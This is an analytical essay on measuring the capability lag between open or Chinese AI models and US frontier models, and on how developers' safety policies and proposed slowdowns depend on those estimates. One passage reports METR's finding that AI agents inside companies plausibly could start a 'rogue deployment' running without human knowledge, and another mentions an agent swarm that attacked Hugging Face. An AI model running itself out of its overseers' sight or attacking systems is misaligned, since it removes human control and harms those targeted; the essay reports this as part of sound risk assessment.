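The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both general ability and hacking. The table's most recent figure, from October, appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

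| Tester and date | Comparison | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models up to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | General | 6 months |
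| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it concluded that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Epoch's October figure doesn't show that the gap has since widened, because Epoch used different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

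The choice of test matters even for a single model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The next table adds Z.ai's own claim and a calculation from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) based on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closest American model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
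| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. In its long simulations, a model has to break into a company network step by step. AISI treats the longer lag in the simulations as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulations than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

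Even one set of results can give several estimates of how far behind a rival is. In May, Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind closed ones on its index. It put the lag at four months, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

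These rules probably explain much of the difference between Epoch's two general comparisons. Epoch found that open models were an average of three months behind closed ones from January 2023 to October 2025. Chinese models were seven months behind American ones over nearly the same period, although most of the leading Chinese models were open. The Chinese comparison treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point. It also leaves out American open models, such as Meta's Llama, which sometimes led the open group.

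The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored slightly lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. By 28 May the measured lag had grown to more than six months, though neither model had changed. Epoch measures the lag every day and averages it, while AISI and CAISI measure it from one release to another. Epoch's method therefore gives a longer lag, all else being equal.

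Each of these lags is the time since the leader was at the laggard's current level, which may differ from the time the laggard needs to reach the leader's current level. A rival 8 points behind would need about seven months to catch up to that level if it improved by 14 points a year, but less than five if it improved by 20. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. A score gap and an estimate of the rival's rate of improvement are more useful for the decision about a deployment limit than a single number of months.

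Few of these estimates help an American company that is worried about another American company. In Epoch's May data, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's and Anthropic's best publicly available models scored 157 and 156, and Meta's scored 155. The four-point gap between OpenAI and Meta is about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. But their error ranges overlap, from 156 to 167 for OpenAI's model and from 151 to 164 for Meta's, so the index can't reliably rank them.

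### Chips, publications and intelligence reports

Analysts estimate how large a model a rival could train, and how many copies it could run, by counting its chips and data centres. They use sales figures, satellite photographs and records of electricity supply. They can often see a large data centre months before it opens, so this method can give earlier warning than testing a finished model. It is less reliable for working out who uses the chips and for what, because a developer can rent computing power in another country, buy through intermediaries, or use most of its chips to serve customers instead of training new models.

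Computing power is also an unreliable guide to capability. In the data behind Epoch AI's May estimate, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six and a half months later, scored 148. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in training, roughly 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5, which used about 5.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch calls its training figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would have used more than eight times as many calculations as Kimi K2.5. An analyst who ranked developers only by computing power would have put Moonshot much too far behind.

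Publications can explain how a rival got its results. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers often release technical reports with their models, which can show other companies how efficiently these developers use their chips. The reports describe work usually finished some months earlier, and the developer decides what to include. A lack of publications is hard to interpret. In 1942, Georgy Flerov correctly inferred a secret bomb project from missing American papers, but a company today may stop publishing simply to protect its products.

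Hiring and financial records show what a developer is preparing to do. Job advertisements may show that it is building a new team, though that team may produce nothing useful for a year. Z.ai's stock market listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 made its finances easier to follow, and according to CAISI's assessment, it had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Such figures show what the company can afford, but they are weak evidence of how good its models are, since a small company can spend its money better than a large one.

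State intelligence could in principle cover what the other sources miss, including unreleased systems and plans. An agent inside a laboratory might report an advance within days, while an intercepted document might be months old. Outsiders can't easily check the accuracy of this intelligence, because agencies seldom publish their estimates. The agencies face the same problems they had with Soviet missiles: partial coverage, possible deception, and colleagues who benefit from a high estimate.

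The government bodies CAISI and AISI work mainly by testing models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. To test the capabilities of the strongest American models, it used versions without some of the safeguards that the public versions have, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. A government with this kind of access may know more about its own country's developers than about their foreign rivals.

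### What developers have not released

Anthropic had a version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, by 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it publicly described the model in its *System Card* (2026) as its most capable to date, but withheld it from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's public flagship remained an Opus model until Fable 5 arrived in June, more than three months after the company first had Mythos Preview.

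A rival that tested only Anthropic's public models would have underestimated the company's capabilities. CAISI later compared the restricted Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, the last public flagship before Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent. On PortBench, they scored 80 and 61 percent. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted model in April. If so, Anthropic was not the only developer whose public models were less capable than its internal ones.

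The effect on the estimated gap depends on how long each side keeps a model before releasing it:

actual gap = gap between releases + leader's holding time − laggard's holding time

Suppose two rivals release equally capable models four months apart. If the leader had its model for three and a half months before release and the laggard had its own for half a month, the actual gap is seven months. If the leader had its model for half a month and the laggard for two months, the gap is only two and a half months. Public tests can therefore make a lead look too small or too large. They seem more likely to make it look too small when leaders hold back their most dangerous models, but outsiders would need to know how long each rival had its model before release to be sure.

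Epoch AI acknowledges part of this problem. Its index includes only models with enough public test results, and it says that leading developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch therefore thinks its four-month estimate may be too low.

METR, the testing organisation that Fudenberg and Koh suggest as a possible monitor, has shown that outsiders can examine AI companies' models more closely. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, which METR published in May as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the company used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive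 to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

METR was assessing that risk, not ranking the companies for one another's benefit. A ranking would also have reached the public at least six weeks after the study period ended, and a company can train a new model in that time. No Chinese developer took part. The study shows that companies will let an outsider examine their internal models, which is the hardest part of monitoring a mutual slowdown. A slowdown monitor would also need to report more often and cover every serious competitor.

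### Two surprises

In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised its American competitors with R1, a "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first models of this kind only four months earlier. As *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* points out, open models had previously needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

There were public warning signs before DeepSeek released R1. Less than four weeks earlier, it had released V3, the model on which it built R1. Epoch later scored V3 at 133 on the index, above the 129 it gave the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released the month before V3. An estimate based on computing power would have been less useful. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet R1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4.

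Some of the alarm about R1 may still have been excessive. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model with high test scores isn't necessarily useful to customers.

The second surprise came on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and companies had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published,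 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that the model had overturned the usual estimate that China was six to eight months behind.

A week later, the British and American institutes published a less dramatic result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in 41 attempts. The best American models did so in about 20. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire took the assessment to mean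 that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in hacking.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary, and they used only ExploitBench to place Kimi K3 on their overall hacking scale. Still, six months is within the 4-to-7-month range that AISI had already published for open models. Kimi K3's hacking ability was therefore roughly what an analyst would have expected from earlier tests.

The lag behind American models in general ability did shrink, but comparing results from different tests exaggerated the change. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, the first American model to score higher than Kimi K3 was apparently Fable 5, which was only about five weeks old. Comparing these two results suggests that the lag shrank by almost seven months in less than three. But GLM-5.2 was already only 3.4 months behind on the index in June,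 so the lag on that index fell by a little over two months.

Moonshot was a plausible company to close the gap. In November 2025, CAISI had judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model. Analysts who assumed that one DeepSeek model's eight-month lag applied to all of China were relying on the wrong developer. They also needed to allow for models that Chinese companies had not yet released.

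Both surprises came from underestimates, unlike the missile gap. Models that turn out worse than expected rarely make the news, so these two cases don't show that estimates of Chinese AI are generally too low.

### When a rival learns from the leader's models

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A laggard can ask a leader's model many questions and train its own model to give similar answers. This usually takes much less computing power than finding a way to produce such answers from scratch.

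Distillation gives the lagging developer a real capability, since a program its model writes works no matter where the model learned to write it. Tests therefore measure what a distilled model can do now, at least on the tasks tested, but they are a poor guide to what its developer could build without the leader's help.

Distillation may also make progress uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. This could happen because American companies block their public models from helping with serious attacks, which leaves less for a rival to copy. But Moonshot could also have put less effort into hacking, and the test results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

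Whether a rival makes its own discoveries or depends on distillation matters most to a leader considering whether to hold back a model. Suppose a rival is four months behind on tests, and the leader could delay its next release by six months to make it safer. If the rival makes its own discoveries at the leader's usual pace, it could pass the leader's last public model before the delay ends. If it depends on distillation, the delay deprives it of new answers to copy, so it may slow down too. The leader can then be more cautious than the test scores alone would justify, as long as no other leading developer releases a similar model for the rival to learn from.

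An analyst can look for signs that a developer relies on distilling its rivals' models. Such a developer should improve soon after rivals release new models, do worse on private tests than on public ones, and score higher than expected for its computing power. But an independent developer could also score higher than expected if its methods are efficient, or do worse on private tests if it tunes its models to public ones. The timing is ambiguous too, since competitors often discover similar methods at about the same time. The clearest evidence would probably be the leader's own records of who has been querying its models, which other developers and the public can't normally check.

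## Rules that tie a developer's limits to its rivals' progress

Estimates of rivals' capabilities already affect how cautious the leading AI developers promise to be. Anthropic commits to delaying a dangerous system in two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker safeguards. Amodei has argued that American companies together can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. A wrong or three-month-old estimate would do much more damage under some of these rules than under others.

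### Anthropic's promise to wait if it is ahead

Anthropic's earlier policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had also committed to pausing development if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that approach in February. The company reasoned that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic had let people think the promise was firmer than it was.

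In its July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
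- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then at least match their precautions, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it for about the same cost or less, it will try to match the result, but it won't necessarily delay.

A highly capable model is one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

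To be bound by the first promise, Anthropic has to forecast every competitor's progress, including on unreleased systems. Suppose it has five serious competitors and is 90 percent sure that each one, independently of the others, won't soon have such a model. It is then only 59 percent sure that none of them will. To be 95 percent sure that none will, it would have to be about 99 percent sure about each. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. It also doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead".

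If Anthropic overestimates a rival, as the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force, it has no duty to wait, even when it could have waited safely. If it underestimates a rival, it waits while the rival catches up, but the duty ends as soon as Anthropic notices. The rule therefore protects Anthropic from losing its lead by mistake much better than it protects everyone else from an unnecessary race. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, so it could order its six-week delay in November without first reaching any conclusion about its rivals.

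Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about how its competitors' capabilities and safeguards compare with its own in a risk report, which comes out every three to six months and may rest on information up to 30 days old. A comparison could therefore be seven months old before a new one replaces it, which is about as long as most estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Anthropic can compare itself with competitors more often, but the timetable doesn't require it to.

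### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

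Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause. In the 2025 versions, the company says that whether it adopts the framework's protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework refers to rivals only indirectly. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning one that nobody could carry out with existing tools. A rival's release can therefore change whether Meta stops, because a dangerous ability that is already available elsewhere is no longer unique to Meta's model.

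| Developer | What it must know about rivals | Who judges | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if ahead | Whether any will soon have a highly capable model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Clear evidence" that none will |
| Anthropic, if rivals are careful | Whether all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained | The same | "Strong evidence" |
| OpenAI | Whether one has released a high-risk system with weaker safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Rigorous confirmation |
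| Google DeepMind | Whether others adopt similar protections | Google's internal councils | Not specified |
| Meta | Whether existing models and tools already make an attack possible | Meta's leadership | Its own assessment of the threat |

OpenAI's clause depends on something that has already happened, so evidence for it is easier to get than evidence for Anthropic's forecast. Government testers can assess a new open-weight model within weeks. Their findings may also stay accurate for longer, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A three-month-old finding that such a model is dangerous is still correct, whereas a rival may have added safeguards to a closed model since it was tested.

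A wrong estimate is more serious. Suppose two companies have equally strong safeguards and the same clause, but each thinks the other's safeguards are 10 percent weaker than they are. The first lowers its safeguards to just above its estimate of the other's. The second then underestimates the first's new level and lowers its own further. After five steps, the safeguards are at 59 percent of their original strength, though each company believes it has always been the more careful one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should eventually stop this process if OpenAI applies it strictly.

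Meta's test is vulnerable to exaggerated news about rivals. A company that relied on the first press reports about Kimi K3, before the British and American institutes had tested it, could have wrongly concluded that a dangerous hacking ability was already public.

OpenAI's clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of rule, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. All leading developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, so that careful companies wouldn't suffer commercially. A developer would then need to know whether its rivals were complying, but not how far ahead or behind they were.

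The thresholds need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI has published figures on how the perplexity of its own models has changed, so the proposal already involves voluntarily revealing some information to rivals. But perplexities are comparable only if everyone measures them on the same text in the same way, and a low score doesn't show that developers can control the model.

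### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In the second step, he argued, American companies can't slow down by more than their lead without being overtaken by Chinese projects that haven't slowed.

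If Chinese developers keep advancing at the usual American pace, American companies can delay their own progress by the length of their lead before China catches up. With a seven-month lead, they could stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen. Either way, they would then reach each new level of capability seven months later than they would have without slowing down.

A seven-month lead is shorter than Amodei wants. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants to enlarge the lead as part of his answer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

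ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the existing lead may already allow a longer slowdown than this. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't distill American models or copy methods that already work. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy. Suppose American companies with a seven-month lead work at half speed and Chinese progress falls to three-quarters speed as a result. The lead then lasts 28 months and allows a 14-month delay, which is within the range Amodei hopes for. But if the Americans count on this and Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead is gone after 14 months. How much the rival depends on the leader therefore matters as much as the size of the gap, and is harder to measure.

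If the American companies overestimate their lead, the slowdown also has to be shorter than planned. Suppose the true lead is four months instead of seven, and the Americans work at half speed while China doesn't slow. The two would be level after eight months, and if the Americans went on for the planned fourteen, they would finish three months behind. An old estimate does less harm. At these speeds the lead shrinks by a month and a half every three months, so companies with a three-month-old estimate could allow for its age by ending the slowdown when their estimated lead is down to a month and a half. Both problems are manageable if the companies keep measuring the gap and can speed up again, but much worse if they fix the length of the slowdown in advance.

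Tying the slowdown to the lead also gives a rival a reason to look weak, because the Americans hold back longer when their lead appears larger. So far, Chinese developers have mostly released strong models and advertised their results, presumably because they want customers. But the Chinese government could tell them to stop publishing if it decided to exploit an American slowdown.

Amodei's limit concerns China, but an American company usually has closer competitors at home. The leading American developers' public models are too close in capability to rank reliably, so none of these companies could slow down much alone without falling behind. This is why he wants companies in democracies to slow down together. He acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

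### How large a lead is enough

On a visit to Washington, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, kept hearing that the United States should extend its lead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, no measurement of the lead could show that it was time to slow down.

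Qian thinks fear of China has more influence on this debate than measured capability does. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people still say China is catching up or winning. They also point to other advantages that matter less than they seem to. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and what Chinese developers lack is advanced chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

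If Qian is right, better estimates of Chinese capability would be of little use in setting limits, because no finding would change the decision. The missile gap supports this view, since the American build-up continued after satellite photographs corrected the estimate of Soviet missiles. But estimates seem to have some influence, since they reassured American officials until Kimi K3 appeared.

Amodei's reasoning could also supply the missing number. The measured lead has to cover the planned delay, the likely error in the estimate, and the lead lost before the leader sees new results. Suppose the error is three months and the leader works at half speed with information that is three months old, so that it loses 1.5 months of its lead. A six-month delay would then need a measured lead of 10.5 months, which is more than most tests show. A two-month delay would need 6.5 months, which some tests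 do show. These rough figures include no margin of superiority at the end. Anyone who wants one would have to add it and say how large it is, as Qian asks.

### Evaluators inside companies

As a first step, Amodei proposes that each leading developer give a team of outsiders continuing access, much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Six American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) then signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

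On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what it removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

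These terms took some negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Information a company considers secret can also be important evidence about a model's risks. Some experts doubt that the evaluators can be fully independent, since the companies choose them.

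Rivals will probably learn something from METR's reports, because an assessment of a model's risks has to describe what the model can do. If the reports cover unreleased models, other developers may hear about an advance before the model is released, though they probably won't learn how to reproduce it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, although it can make exceptions when the stakes justify them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the METR team inside the company has found.

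These barriers protect secrets, but they also prevent the comparison that Anthropic's own policy requires. To know whether it has a significant lead, Anthropic would have to know what its competitors have developed but not released. Evaluators working inside several companies could tell it, but only if they were allowed to share their findings with each other. Perhaps they could jointly answer one narrow question, such as whether any company is within three months of the leader.

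The evaluators currently check whether a company follows its stated practices. They don't need to estimate anyone's lead to do this, so a mistake about a rival's capability can't undermine the arrangement. Monitoring a mutual slowdown would be harder. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the other companies would have to learn of any cheating before the cheat could build a useful lead, and a report three months late might be too slow. METR has asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that Congress pass a law on advanced AI with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how far AI systems may speed up their own development, and pacing. A law could bring in American companies that won't volunteer, but it couldn't put evaluators inside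 Chinese companies.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue on AI. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the channel and asked the United States to keep its controls on chip exports.

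The American and Chinese governments are far from agreeing to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump rejecting the idea because "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That is a fair description of the export controls, which Amodei openly wants in order to keep China behind. A government that expects its rival to use capability estimates to hold it back has little reason to help make them accurate.

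An incident channel reveals much less than an evaluator would. Each side learns only about the accidents the other chooses to report, and perhaps a little about what the system involved could do. But it could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick and credible explanation could stop them from retaliating.

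That would work even if both governments were badly wrong about each other's capabilities, because the message concerns one event, but not if the message came three months late. The recipient also has to believe it, and a state that had launched an attack would also call it an accident. Regular contact between officials and some way of checking records would help. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Without such tools, the dialogue can't do much to verify either side's progress.

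### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that needs no agreement between states. A state would not try to dominate the others through AI because it would expect them to wreck its project first, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. The three think states are already close to this situation because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage.

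For the threat to work, each state has to know where its rivals' most advanced projects are and how soon one of them could give its owner a decisive advantage. It must also be able to tell such a project from ordinary commercial work, which uses the same chips and often the same models. The state under threat has to believe that its rivals are watching and able to act. It also has to be able to show them that it has stopped, because otherwise it has nothing to gain by stopping.

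If a state underestimates a rival's progress, it acts too late or not at all, and if it overestimates it, it may attack a nuclear-armed country over a system that posed no special danger. A state can't undo an air strike, whereas an American company that slowed down by mistake can speed up again.

Old information makes a mistaken attack more likely. Suppose a project needs six months to get from the first clear warning sign to a decisive advantage, and sabotage takes two months to prepare and carry out. A state that has current information can watch for four months before it has to decide. If its information is three months old, it must decide based on how the project looked after one month, when many harmless projects would look the same. If the project needs less than five months, the state sees the warning sign too late to stop it, so a state that wants to be safe has to attack before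 it sees one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise the danger of misjudgement and favour more transparency between states, including AI-assisted inspections. This could reduce misjudgements, but an inspector who can find the critical data centres also learns where to strike. A state that feared an attack might therefore hide or harden its projects, making its rivals' estimates worse and a mistaken attack more likely.
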